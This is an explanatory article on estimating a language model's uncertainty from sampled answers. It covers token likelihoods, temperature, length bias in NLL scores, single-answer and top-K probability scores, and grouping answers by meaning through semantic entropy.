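# Estimating a language model's uncertainty by clustering sampled answers, using likelihood and length

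## What repeated answers reveal about a model's confidence

A large language model tends to write wrong answers as fluently as right ones. Uncertainty estimation is the attempt to give an answer, or a question, a number that separates reliable cases from doubtful ones. The crudest method is to ask the model how sure it is. *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes three other families of methods, which use the probabilities and internal states behind an answer, check whether several answers agree, or group several answers by meaning. These methods are easy to combine. For example, one can ask the same question ten times, record each answer's probability and length, group the answers, and compute a score from the result.

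### Tokens and the probability of an answer

Language models read and write tokens, which may be words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. Given the text so far, the model computes a raw score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts these scores into probabilities, called the next-token distribution, by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, give a toy example from customer support with four candidate tokens, which stand for looking up an order, escalating the case, asking for clarification and denying the request. Softmax converts their scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0 into probabilities of 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019.

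A procedure called the decoder then picks one token. It can always take the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding, or draw at random according to the probabilities, so that "look up the order" comes out about 64 times in 100. The decoder adds the chosen token to the text, and the model computes a new distribution for the longer text. This repeats until the decoder picks a special end token or the answer reaches a length limit. A sampled answer is one complete response drawn at random in this way.

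A language model computes the same probabilities each time if its weights, input and numerical conditions stay the same. Ten sampled answers are then ten draws from one fixed distribution, so their spread gives information about the model. Hydari and Iqbal list several things that can change these conditions in deployed systems, including search results, live databases, new model versions and the way a server batches requests. If a chatbot retrieves different web pages on each run, the runs no longer share an input, and some of the spread comes from differences between the pages.

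The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on the question and on the tokens before it. For a question *x* and an answer *y* with *n* tokens:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

If someone asks a model for the capital of Australia, it might give the token "Syd" a probability of 0.7, then "ney" 0.99, then a full stop 0.9. The answer "Sydney." would then have a probability of 0.7 × 0.99 × 0.9, or about 0.62. Only the first of these probabilities reflects doubt about geography. The 0.99 is high because very little else can follow "Syd".

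An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, none of which is greater than 1, so it tends to fall as the answer gets longer. Twenty tokens at 0.9 each give a probability of only 0.12, even though the model's confidence was fairly high at every step. Researchers therefore often use the average negative log-likelihood (average NLL), which is minus the logarithm of the answer's probability divided by the number of tokens. Length is also worth recording separately, because dividing by it may not remove its influence.

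The full distribution over answers is too large to write out. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, Hydari and Iqbal count about 9.5 × 10⁹³ possible sequences of twenty tokens. The practical substitute is to sample a handful of answers and treat them as a rough approximation of the full distribution.

### Temperature

How much the answers vary also depends on a setting called temperature. The decoder divides every raw score by the temperature before applying softmax. The table below shows the probabilities that Hydari and Iqbal's four scores give at three temperatures. The last column, calculated from these probabilities, shows the chance that two independent draws pick the same token.

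| Temperature | Look up | Escalate | Clarify | Deny | Two draws match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.869 | 0.087 | 0.043 | 0.001 | 76% |
| 1 | 0.637 | 0.202 | 0.142 | 0.019 | 47% |
| 2 | 0.453 | 0.255 | 0.214 | 0.079 | 32% |

The model and its raw scores are the same in all three rows, but the rate of agreement in the top row is more than double that in the bottom row. Temperature 1 leaves the model's distribution unchanged. *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) explains that higher temperatures push the distribution towards a uniform one and lower temperatures push it towards a single outcome. Temperature 0 would mean dividing by zero, so software usually treats it as greedy or nearly greedy decoding. Ten identical answers at temperature 0 are therefore not evidence of confidence.

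Top-k and top-p sampling have a similar effect. At each step, top-k keeps only the *k* most probable tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. Both exclude the less probable tokens, which would have produced some of the disagreement between answers.

Users can't always choose the sampling settings. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, written for developers who use the model through OpenRouter, Anthropic's Claude 5 Sonnet ignores temperature, top-p and top-k. Developers can still ask the same question repeatedly, but they can't use these settings to control how much the answers vary.

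### Uncertainty, confidence and correctness

Suppose we ask a model for the capital of Australia ten times, and it answers "Sydney" eight times and "Canberra" twice. Uncertainty is the spread of those answers, so there is one value for the whole question. Each answer has its own confidence, which we can estimate from its share of the samples as 0.8 for Sydney and 0.2 for Canberra. Correctness depends on the actual capital, which is Canberra, so the model's more frequent answer is wrong.

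*Generating with Confidence* (Lin, Trivedi and Sun, 2023) distinguishes uncertainty, which depends only on the input, from confidence, which depends on both the input and a particular answer. In the paper's example of a bell curve, the variance describes the whole curve, while confidence in a particular value can depend on how many standard deviations it is from the mean. A single uncertainty value for the Australian question applies equally to "Sydney" and "Canberra", so it cannot help anyone choose between them.

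Researchers use these words loosely. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) explains the difference between the two but still treats them as opposites, because its method cannot enumerate the possible answers. *SIMBA UQ* (Bhattacharjya, Ganesan and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter meaning, in which confidence is the probability that a response is correct. By that definition, the 0.8 for Sydney is only a poor estimate of confidence. A more neutral term is "confidence signal", meaning any number computed from a model's output and used to predict whether an answer is correct. The share of matching answers and average NLL are both confidence signals.

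*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (2026), which concerns models that issue commands to other software, distinguishes uncertainty estimators that use the token likelihoods of a single greedy answer from those that sample ten answers at temperature 1 and combine them after clustering.

A model can give a wide spread of answers even when it knows the subject. Lin and colleagues give the example of asking in 2023 when the Philadelphia Eagles last won the Super Bowl. The game took place in February 2018 but belonged to the 2017 season, so either year is defensible, and a well-informed model could split between them. Spread that comes from the question or the data is usually called aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty is the part that a better model or more training data could remove. Counting answers gives the total of the two, and separating them is hard.

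### Entropy

The standard measure of spread is entropy. For outcomes with probabilities *pᵢ* it is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

With two outcomes, entropy is highest for a 50–50 split, at 0.69, and is zero for a 100–0 split. The ten answers about Australia split eight to two, so their entropy is 0.50. These values use natural logarithms. With base 2, a 50–50 split has an entropy of exactly 1 bit.

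If the counts were swapped, with eight "Canberra" answers and two "Sydney" answers, the entropy would still be 0.50. The formula uses only each answer's share of the samples, not whether the answer is correct.

Entropy also depends on what counts as an outcome, an issue that didn't arise in the Australian example because its answers were single words. If a model replies "Sydney", "It's Sydney" and "The capital is Sydney", counting distinct strings gives three outcomes, though the model has given one answer in three wordings. Semantic entropy, the measure in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023), is entropy over groups of answers that share a meaning. Calculating it therefore requires a way to decide which answers belong in the same group.

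### Two ways to group the same answers

Clustering means sorting items into groups by similarity, without any labels showing which group is correct. The person doing it chooses what "similar" means, and sampled answers can be compared in two quite different ways.

One way to compare sampled answers is to group them by meaning. Lin and colleagues give an example with three responses to the question of which city had Zeus as its patron god: "Olympia", "Zeus was the patron god of Olympia, Greece", and "Corinth". The first two mean the same thing, so they form one meaning cluster and "Corinth" forms another. Agreement is the share of answers in the largest cluster, here two thirds.

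The other way is to group answers by numeric features such as average NLL and length. Suppose "Olympia" has 2 tokens and an average NLL of 0.5, "Corinth" has 2 tokens and an average NLL of 0.6, and the full sentence has 11 tokens and an average NLL of 0.2. Clustering on these features would group the two short answers, which contradict each other, and separate the full sentence from the short answer it agrees with.

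Both groupings are valid. Meaning clusters show how many different claims appear in the model's answers and how often each one appears. Feature clusters group answers with similar probability per token and similar length, regardless of what they claim. A feature cluster might still help predict correctness, for instance if long answers with high average NLL were wrong more often than the rest. That would be an empirical finding about a particular model and set of questions, since the definition of the cluster doesn't guarantee it.

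The same caution applies to meaning clusters. Chen, Da and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that the mainstream methods of estimating a language model's uncertainty are all forms of unsupervised clustering. These methods don't use labels for which answers are true, so on their account the methods measure how consistent a model's output is and cannot measure whether it is correct. The swapped counts for Canberra and Sydney illustrate this limit.

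People who use these methods mostly accept that consistency and correctness differ, but they assume, as Bhattacharjya and colleagues state openly, that a response is more likely to be right if it resembles the others. This is plausible when a model has no settled answer and produces something different on each run. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, accordingly aim to detect only what they call confabulations, which are answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. The assumption is much less plausible for an error that the model has learned firmly and repeats every time. How far sampled answers can be trusted therefore depends largely on which kind of error is more common, and measuring that requires questions with known answers.

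### From sampled answers to a tested score

Such tests mostly use two measures, AUROC and calibration. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance. Calibration is how closely the stated confidence matches the observed rate of correct answers. If a score is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers with a confidence of 0.8 are right. A score can do well on one measure and badly on the other. For example, halving every confidence in a well-calibrated score makes it badly calibrated but leaves its AUROC unchanged, because the ranking stays the same.

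The whole procedure runs in this order:

1. Sample several answers to the same question, with the same prompt and settings.
2. Record the features of each answer, such as its average NLL and its length. The likelihoods require a provider that discloses token probabilities; without them, only the text and its length remain.
3. Group the answers, by meaning or by their numeric features. Features in different units need a common scale first.
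4. Compute a score from the groups, the features or both.
5. Test the score on many questions whose answers are known. A grader, which can be a fixed rule, a text-similarity metric or another model, labels each answer correct or incorrect, and the tester compares the labels with the scores.

The simplest use of the finished score is to decide when the system should abstain. Xia and colleagues describe a system that compares the score with a threshold and replies "I do not know" when the score is below it. The system can also pass the question to a human, which makes more sense in medicine or law, where refusing to answer can also do harm. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) adds two more options, asking the user to clarify the question and switching the model to longer reasoning.

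A confidence score used with a threshold only needs to rank well, provided that someone has set the cut-off on questions with known answers. A doctor who reads "80% confident" on a screen also needs the score to be calibrated. Choosing the best of several answers to one question requires a confidence signal that varies from answer to answer, because the uncertainty of the question is the same for every candidate.

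## Sampling answers and recording their likelihood and length

The first two steps are to draw several answers to the same question and to record the likelihood and length of each. The same model can look sure or unsure depending on the prompt, the temperature and the number of samples. Most of the experiments described here use open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, because anyone can read all of their probabilities. These models are much weaker than the leading models of late 2026, so the comparisons between methods are more useful than the exact figures.

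### The form of the answer

The prompt should specify the form of the answer. Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter (2024), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs*, asked six models the same questions twice, once for a short phrase and once for a full sentence. When another language model graded the answers, the AUROC of their likelihood score averaged 0.72 for phrases and 0.62 for sentences. Semantic entropy computed from cluster counts fell by about as much, from 0.71 to 0.61. This is probably partly because a full sentence has many tokens unrelated to the fact in question, whose probabilities add noise.

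### How many samples

Ten samples per question is a common choice, but it estimates the model's distribution only roughly. If a model answers "Sydney" 80% of the time, the share of "Sydney" in ten samples has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 10), or about 0.13. Halving that error takes forty samples. Even a model that departs from its usual answer a quarter of the time will give that answer ten times in a row in about one of every eighteen sets of ten samples.

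Small samples also make the entropy estimate too low on average, because answers missing from the sample add nothing to it. An answer that the model gives 10% of the time is missing from 59% of five-sample sets, 35% of ten-sample sets and 4% of thirty-sample sets. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compares semantic entropy from cluster counts with a reference value that uses 100 samples and their likelihoods, and finds that typical sample sizes give underestimates. Corrections for unseen answers can overshoot, as in a few of the paper's cases where a very rare meaning turned up early and the corrected estimate greatly exaggerated how much was still unseen. *SENECA* (2026), which proposes its own small-sample method, notes that no unbiased estimator of entropy exists in general.

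The number of samples needed for a stable estimate depends on the task. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* (2025) had GPT-4o write programs for 175 coding problems and grouped equivalent programs. The entropy rose from 1.22 with five samples to 2.23 with thirty, and grew much more slowly after that. Trivia questions usually have far fewer plausible answers than coding problems, so they should need fewer samples.

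*Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) divides the entropy of *k* samples by log *k*, its largest possible value, so that results with different sample sizes share a range from 0 to 1. The normalised values still aren't equivalent across sample sizes. If a model splits evenly between two answers, the entropy is 0.69 at any sample size, but the normalised value is 0.43 with five samples, 0.30 with ten and 0.20 with thirty. Drawing the same number of samples for every question is safer.

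### Duplicates and beam search

Random sampling often returns the same string more than once. In *Don't Throw Away Your Beams*, Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues (2026) sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions from Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google. When the answer was two to four tokens long, 30–50% of the samples repeated an earlier one, compared with about 17% when it was eight or more tokens long.

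These repeats matter for a score based on agreement, which measures how often the sampled answers match. If the score uses token probabilities instead, one sample of "Sydney" gives the exact probability of that string, and further copies add no information.

Beam search avoids duplicates. At each step it extends a fixed number of partial answers, say ten, and keeps the ten most probable results, so it ends with ten different answers of high probability. Each appears exactly once, so counting them would be meaningless. Fadeeva and colleagues instead weight each candidate *bᵢ* by its probability:

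$$w_i = \frac{p(b_i \mid x)}{\sum_{j=1}^{M} p(b_j \mid x)}$$

Their simplest score, dissimilarity, is the weighted average difference between the candidates and the answer *y\** that the model actually gave:

$$U(y^* \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} w_i \,\bigl(1 - s(b_i, y^*)\bigr)$$

Here *s* is a similarity between 0 and 1, which a separate model estimates.

Beam search leaves out every answer beyond its *M* candidates, which causes some bias, but it gives the same result on every run. The paper proves that beam search has a smaller expected error than random sampling whenever the candidates hold more than 1 − 1/(2√*M*) of the total probability, which is 84% for ten candidates. Only 22.7% of the trivia questions met that condition. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and in the experiments beam search helped in more cases than the condition guarantees.

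The main measure in those experiments was the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR), which tracks how fast the average quality of the remaining answers improves as the most uncertain ones are discarded. It is 0 for discarding at random and 1 for discarding in the perfect order. Averaged over six datasets, beam search improved the PRR of dissimilarity for all six models. For the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 8B, it rose from 0.505 to 0.543 and only from 0.477 to 0.478, respectively. On trivia questions, beam search stopped improving at about five candidates, while random sampling improved more slowly and stayed lower. Two candidates were enough for multiple-choice questions. Beam search's advantage became negligible for answers of about seven tokens or more, and Fadeeva and colleagues tested only short-form questions.

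Park and Cho, in *Efficient semantic uncertainty quantification in language models via diversity-steered sampling*, still sample answers at random, but lower the score of any token that would make a new answer resemble an earlier one in meaning. This distorts the distribution, so they weight each answer by the ratio of its original probability to its probability under the altered sampler. With 16 samples from Llama 3 8B, the AUROC of semantic entropy rose from 0.68 to 0.77 on questions about short stories and from 0.79 to 0.84 on trivia. The method is slower because it has to generate the answers one at a time.

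### Temperature

Sampling at temperatures below 1 understates the model's uncertainty. *HACK* (2025) tested Mistral models at temperatures 1 and 0.5 and found more wrong answers with low semantic entropy at 0.5. In *Inv-Entropy* (2025), semantic entropy on Llama 3.1 8B improved on all three of the paper's measures each time the temperature was raised, from 0.3 to 0.7, then 1.0, then 1.4. One measure rose from 0.548 to 0.773 over that range.

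Raising the sampling temperature can help or hurt, depending on the model and the questions. Park and Cho found that going from temperature 1 to 2 raised the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.69 for one model on the story questions, but lowered it from 0.70 to 0.55 for Llama 3 8B on ambiguous questions. Fadeeva and colleagues, whose temperature test also reweights the samples, got their best random-sampling result for Gemma on trivia at temperature 1, with a PRR of 0.742, compared with 0.703 at 0.7 and 0.680 at 1.7. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) reports that an optimised temperature beats the fixed values of 0.5 and 1.0 used in earlier work. Without labelled questions to tune on, a temperature of 1 is a sensible default.

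When answers are sampled at a temperature other than 1, the recorded likelihoods may not match the probabilities used to sample them. According to *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025), the OpenAI API and vLLM, a popular program for running open models, typically report log-probabilities at temperature 1, whatever temperature the decoder used. In Hydari and Iqbal's customer-support example, the decoder at temperature 0.5 would choose "look up the order" 87% of the time, while the software reported its temperature-1 probability of 0.637. The recorded NLL still describes the model's original distribution, which is usually the one of interest, but the counts of sampled answers reflect the distribution at the decoder's temperature. Fadeeva and colleagues correct for this by weighting each answer in proportion to *p*^(1 − 1/*T*), where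 *T* is the temperature. Above temperature 1, this gives more weight to probable answers, which are sampled too rarely at those temperatures.

### Which probabilities to record

Total and average NLL need one number per token, the log-probability of the token the decoder chose. Mean token entropy, a related signal, averages the entropy of the next-token distribution over all positions in the answer, so it also needs the probabilities of the tokens the decoder did not choose. Many APIs return only the few most probable alternatives, so the entropy has to be approximated. Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, collected such data from six open models and four OpenAI models, but note that some providers don't offer it.

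*Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* gives a reason to record likelihood even when the main score is agreement. A model might give the same wrong answer every time but assign low probability to its own tokens, and agreement would miss that warning. This can happen when the wording varies while the claim stays the same, or when a low temperature has forced the repetition. It can't happen when every draw at temperature 1 produces exactly the same string, because the probability of that string must then be high.

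Models that reason before answering raise the question of which tokens to count. Suppose a model writes a long trace that ends with "so the capital is Canberra" and then states its final answer. Given that trace, the final "Canberra" has a probability close to 1, however much the model wavered earlier. The probability that reflects the doubt is an average over all the traces *r* that the model might have written:

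$$p(a \mid x) = \sum_r p(r \mid x)\, p(a \mid x, r)$$

Computing this sum is infeasible, but sampling the trace and answer together several times and comparing only the final answers approximates it. The NLL of the whole trace is easy to add up, but it mostly measures how many ways there are to phrase the reasoning. The recorded length should cover the same tokens as the NLL, with the trace length in a separate column.

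*Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) measures the entropy of several completions sampled at each step of a reasoning trace. On 300 problems, with five completions per step at temperature 0.7, the model was right 68.8% of the time when the entropy was monotone (it never changed direction during the trace) and 46.9% of the time otherwise. The gap stayed between 14 and 23 percentage points at temperatures from 0.3 to 1.0, with no steady trend.

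### Total and average NLL

Taking the logarithm of an answer's probability turns the product over tokens into a sum. For an answer *y* with *n* tokens:

$$\text{total NLL} = -\ln p(y \mid x) = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \ln p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}), \qquad \text{average NLL} = \frac{\text{total NLL}}{n}$$

Perplexity is *e* raised to the average NLL. A perplexity of 4 means the model was, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens at each step. Perplexity and average NLL rank answers in the same order.

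The table shows eight invented answers to the question "What is the capital of Australia?" They differ in wording and length, and four give the right city.

| Answer | City | Length | Average NLL | Perplexity | Total NLL | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Canberra | 4 | 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.4 | 0.67 |
| B | Canberra | 10 | 0.2 | 1.22 | 2.0 | 0.14 |
| C | Canberra | 16 | 0.2 | 1.22 | 3.2 | 0.041 |
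| D | Canberra | 22 | 0.3 | 1.35 | 6.6 | 0.0014 |
| E | Sydney | 6 | 1.3 | 3.67 | 7.8 | 0.00041 |
| F | Sydney | 12 | 1.2 | 3.32 | 14.4 | 5.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| G | Sydney | 18 | 1.4 | 4.06 | 25.2 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| H | Melbourne | 24 | 1.3 | 3.67 | 31.2 | 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

The eight answers in this example are all different to make the arithmetic easier to follow. In eight real draws, answer A, with a probability of 0.67, would turn up about five times, and answers like G and H would hardly ever appear.

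Each further token can only add to an answer's total NLL. E is wrong, and its average NLL is more than four times that of D, but their totals are close (7.8 for E and 6.6 for D) because E has only 6 tokens and D has 22. Five more tokens at the same average would raise D's total to 8.1 and make the correct answer look less certain than E's "Sydney".

The correlation coefficient measures how closely length and NLL move together. For lengths *ℓᵢ* and values *vᵢ*, with means *ℓ̄* and *v̄*, it is

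$$r = \frac{\sum_i (\ell_i - \bar{\ell})(v_i - \bar{v})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (\ell_i - \bar{\ell})^2 \, \sum_i (v_i - \bar{v})^2}}$$

The mean length is 14 tokens, and the squared deviations from it add up to 368. For total NLL, the mean is 11.35, the squared deviations add up to 904.06, and the products of the paired deviations in length and NLL add up to 368.8, so *r* = 368.8 / √(368 × 904.06), or about 0.64. For average NLL, the mean is 0.75, the squared deviations add up to 2.46, and the products add up to 6.8, so *r* = 6.8 / √(368 × 2.46), or about 0.23, which means that dividing by length removed most of the correlation with length in this set.

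Truncation would distort these figures. If the software stopped every answer at 20 tokens, D and H would both have a recorded length of 20, and their totals would omit the last few tokens. The answers might also end before naming a city. Most APIs report why an answer ended, and this is worth storing so that truncated answers can be redrawn with a higher limit or left out. Limits vary widely between experiments. Fadeeva and colleagues allowed at most 20 new tokens, and Villani and colleagues allowed 128 or 256.

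### Why dividing by length can reverse the bias

The average would be a fair measure if doubt were spread evenly over an answer's tokens, but it usually isn't. In "The capital city of Australia is Sydney", nearly all the factual doubt falls on the first token of "Sydney", and the other words are easy to predict. Suppose that the uncertain token contributes an NLL of *d* and that each token also carries a small cost *c*, which stands for minor choices of wording. Then for *n* tokens:

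$$\text{total NLL} = d + cn, \qquad \text{average NLL} = \frac{d}{n} + c$$

With *d* = 1.2 and *c* = 0.05, a 4-token answer has a total of 1.4 and an average of 0.35. A 24-token answer with the same doubt about the city has a total of 2.4 and an average of 0.10. The longer answer therefore looks less certain by its total but more certain by its average.

Real outputs show both effects. In *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) took 2,000 examples from each of several datasets and fitted a straight line relating each uncertainty score to output length. The table gives the slopes for Llama 3.1 8B on three of the datasets, with lengths normalised. The paper's "perplexity" score is average NLL in the terms used here.

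| Task | Total NLL | Average NLL | Mean token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| German–English translation (WMT14) | +0.445 | −0.076 | −0.113 |
| News summaries (XSum) | +0.142 | −0.261 | −0.283 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | +0.418 | −0.109 | −0.098 |

Total negative log-likelihood (NLL) rises with answer length on every task, while the two averages fall. On the summaries, dividing by length was meant to remove the length trend but produced a stronger one. Average NLL doesn't always fall with length, since it rises slightly in the invented set.

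Villani and colleagues deal with the dilution differently, by using both the mean and the maximum token entropy of an answer. They convert each to its percentile among token entropies from reliable answers, then multiply the two percentiles and take the square root. One very uncertain token therefore still affects the score of a long answer. The method loses power on answers with fewer than ten tokens, which include many answers to trivia questions.

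### Removing the length trend

Vashurin and colleagues propose a correction that works for any score, which is to residualise it on length. They first fit a line that predicts the uncertainty score *u* from the length |*y*| over many outputs:

$$\hat{u}(y) = \alpha |y| + \beta$$

The corrected score is whatever the line fails to predict:

$$u^{\text{deb}}(y) = u(y) - \hat{u}(y)$$

An answer now counts as uncertain if its score is high for its length. The fit needs no correctness labels.

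The line should be fitted to answers from many different questions. Fitting it to the total NLL of just the eight invented answers gives α = 1.00 and β = −2.68. The residuals are negative for all four "Canberra" answers and positive for the other four, as hoped. But A's residual is −0.9 and D's is −12.8, so D looks by far the most certain even though it is the least probable of the correct answers. Among the "Canberra" answers, total NLL rises by only about 0.33 per extra token. The slope of 1.00 comes from mixing them with the much less certain answers, and it overcorrects long answers.

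A larger difficulty is that length sometimes carries real information about correctness. On GSM8K, harder problems tend to need longer solutions, and accuracy fell as outputs got longer. On XSum, longer summaries scored slightly better. Removing the whole trend would throw this information away, so Vashurin and colleagues have a second version for such tasks. It fits another line, which predicts the quality *q* of an output from its length, and subtracts that prediction as well:

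$$\hat{q}(y) = \delta |y| + \gamma, \qquad u^{\text{deb}}(y) = u(y) - \hat{u}(y) - \hat{q}(y)$$

If quality falls with length, subtracting the predicted quality raises the uncertainty scores of long answers again, by an amount learned from data. Fitting the quality prediction requires graded examples, and the uncertainty and quality scores need comparable units, which can be achieved by converting both to z-scores.

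For translation, the paper uses the simple version on the grounds that quality hardly depends on length. This is roughly true, since most of the slopes are below 0.1 in size. However, the paper describes most of them as not statistically significant, while its table shows that 45 of the 72 are.

The next table shows the average change in PRR after the correction. The translation column covers eight language pairs and three models, with quality measured by COMET. The other columns cover two models.

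| Score | Translation | XSum | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total NLL | +0.09 | +0.03 | 0.00 |
| Average NLL | +0.05 | +0.01 | +0.09 |
| Mean token entropy | +0.08 | +0.01 | +0.08 |

The slopes help to explain this pattern. On GSM8K, longer solutions are more often wrong. Total NLL rises with length, so its bias already helped to identify wrong answers, and the correction gained nothing. Average NLL falls with length there, so its bias made wrong answers harder to identify, and the correction raised its PRR from 0.30 to 0.38 for Llama and from 0.25 to 0.36 for Gemma 2 9B. On XSum, the bias helps average NLL and hurts total NLL, which gains the most from the correction. One of the large gains was on Finnish–English translation with Llama, where the PRR of total NLL rose from 0.19 to 0.47. A score that compares the wording of several samples changed very little on most tasks, as expected, because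 it doesn't use likelihoods.

A straight line is a crude model of these trends. In the paper's tests, cubic curves sometimes did slightly better, but quadratic curves lost much of the gain for average NLL on several language pairs.

### The likelihood of a single answer

Aichberger and colleagues argue that one answer is enough, provided that it is the most probable one. Their argument starts from scoring rules, which are functions that penalise a probability forecast according to what actually happens. The logarithmic rule charges minus the log of the probability that the forecast gave to the outcome. If one measures a model's uncertainty by the penalty it should expect on its own outputs, this rule leads to entropy, which depends on the whole distribution and therefore calls for many samples. The zero-one rule charges 1 if the outcome isn't the most probable one and 0 if it is. The expected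 penalty is then

$$1 - \max_y \, p(y \mid x)$$

This depends only on the most probable answer, and ranking questions by it is the same as ranking them by that answer's total NLL. Finding the most probable answer exactly is infeasible, so the paper uses the greedy answer as a stand-in and calls the resulting score G-NLL:

$$\text{G-NLL} = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \ln \max_{v}\, p(v \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where *v* runs over the vocabulary. If A is the greedy answer in the invented set, G-NLL is 0.4.

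The paper also proves bounds on how many samples are needed to estimate each quantity. The bound for the maximum depends on how much probability lies on or near the best answer, while the bound for entropy grows with the square of the range of possible log-probabilities. If a model's best answer has a probability of 0.67, five draws are enough to find it with 95% certainty. If the log-probabilities spanned only the range in the table above, the entropy bound would require about 1,750 draws to get within 1 of the true value. These are worst-case guarantees, and entropy estimates normally settle much sooner, but entropy is still harder to estimate than the maximum.

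The experiments covered six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and three sets of questions. G-NLL had an average AUROC of 0.721. The best of five entropy measures, each using ten samples, was semantic entropy computed from cluster counts, with 0.707. G-NLL ranked first in 13 of the 18 combinations of model, answer form and grader. The NLL of one randomly sampled answer did clearly worse than the NLL of the greedy answer. Beam search, which finds slightly more probable answers, did only slightly better than greedy decoding.

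G-NLL leads by only 0.014, but it needs a tenth as many generations. However, the comparison left out some strong methods. All five of the other methods measure uncertainty about the question, whereas the test is whether one particular answer is correct. Fadeeva and colleagues used the same single-answer likelihood as a baseline, and dissimilarity, which compares ten ordinary samples with the answer given, had a higher PRR for five of their six models. For the base version of Gemma 3 4B, dissimilarity scored 0.630 and the likelihood scored 0.471. G-NLL also treats different wordings as different answers. In the invented set, the most probable string has a probability of 0.67, but the four "Canberra" answers together have 0.85.

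Aichberger and colleagues object to dividing by length because their derivation justifies using the probability of the whole answer, not the average. The evidence is mixed. In their own results, length normalisation improved the entropy measures that use several samples, raising semantic entropy's score, for example, from 0.690 to 0.703. In the experiments of Fadeeva and colleagues, total NLL did slightly better than average NLL for four models and worse, by a larger margin, for the other two. Vashurin and colleagues found that average NLL was often much better than total NLL for translation, at least before their correction. Graders that favour answers of a certain length may account for some of these differences. Total NLL seems a good choice for short factual answers, where lengths vary little, and a poor one for text whose length varies a lot for reasons unrelated to quality.

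### Using the top few probabilities

A single probability can't distinguish a model with one strong rival answer from a model with a hundred weak ones. Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Probabilities Are All You Need*, therefore extend G-NLL to the *K* most probable answers. Their score, PRO (short for "probability only"), is

$$\text{PRO}(x) = -\ln p_K - \sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{p_K}$$

where *p*₁ to *p_K* are the top probabilities in descending order. It is a lower bound on the entropy of the full distribution. Every answer outside the top *K* has a probability of at most *p_K*, so its −ln *p* is at least −ln *p_K*. Replacing the unknown terms in the entropy with this minimum gives

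$$H \ge -\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \ln p_i - \Bigl(1 - \sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i\Bigr) \ln p_K$$

and rearranging the right-hand side gives PRO. With *K* = 1 the sum vanishes and the score is the total NLL of the top answer. For the invented answers it is 0.40 with A alone, 0.93 with A and B, and 1.16 with A, B and C.

A variant of beam search produces ten varied candidate answers. The method keeps every candidate whose probability is at least a threshold α, so *K* may be one when the model is confident and larger when it is less confident. Nguyen and colleagues chose α separately for each model and dataset using about 100 validation questions, and the best values ranged from 0.05 to 0.90. They suggest 0.4 when no validation questions are available.

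Over 15 pairs of models and datasets, PRO had an average AUROC of 0.739, against 0.715 for the total NLL of the top answer and 0.646 for its average NLL. PRO scored best or tied for best in 11 pairs. About two thirds of its lead over total NLL comes from two pairs, both with Llama 2 13B, where AUROC rose from 0.684 to 0.802 on trivia and from 0.600 to 0.716 on science questions. With the two Falcon models, PRO and total NLL were within 0.01 of each other on every dataset. PRO also benefited from a tuned threshold, which total NLL doesn't need. Semantic entropy's low average of 0.618 in the same test deserves some caution because the paper computed it from the beam-search candidates, while the method was designed for random draws.

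## Grouping answers by meaning

Likelihood scores such as G-NLL and PRO treat "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" as two different outcomes. Semantic entropy adds their probabilities together before measuring the spread across meanings. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced the measure in 2023 in *Semantic Uncertainty*, and Farquhar and colleagues extended it in 2024 with a version that needs no token probabilities.

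### The semantic entropy algorithm

The usual test for whether two answers mean the same thing is bidirectional entailment, which counts them as equivalent if each implies the other. "Canberra, a planned city" implies "Canberra", but "Canberra" doesn't imply that the city was planned, so these two answers fail the test.

The method groups answers using a natural language inference (NLI) model, which labels the relation between two texts as entailment, contradiction or neutral. *Semantic Uncertainty* uses a version of DeBERTa-large, a fairly small language model, fine-tuned for this task. The method attaches the question to each answer, because a bare word such as "Canberra" isn't a statement and so implies nothing.

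1. Put the first answer in a cluster of its own.
2. Take the next answer and compare it with one member of each existing cluster, running the NLI model in both directions.
3. If both directions come out as entailment, add the answer to that cluster. If no cluster passes, open a new one.
4. Repeat until every answer has a cluster.
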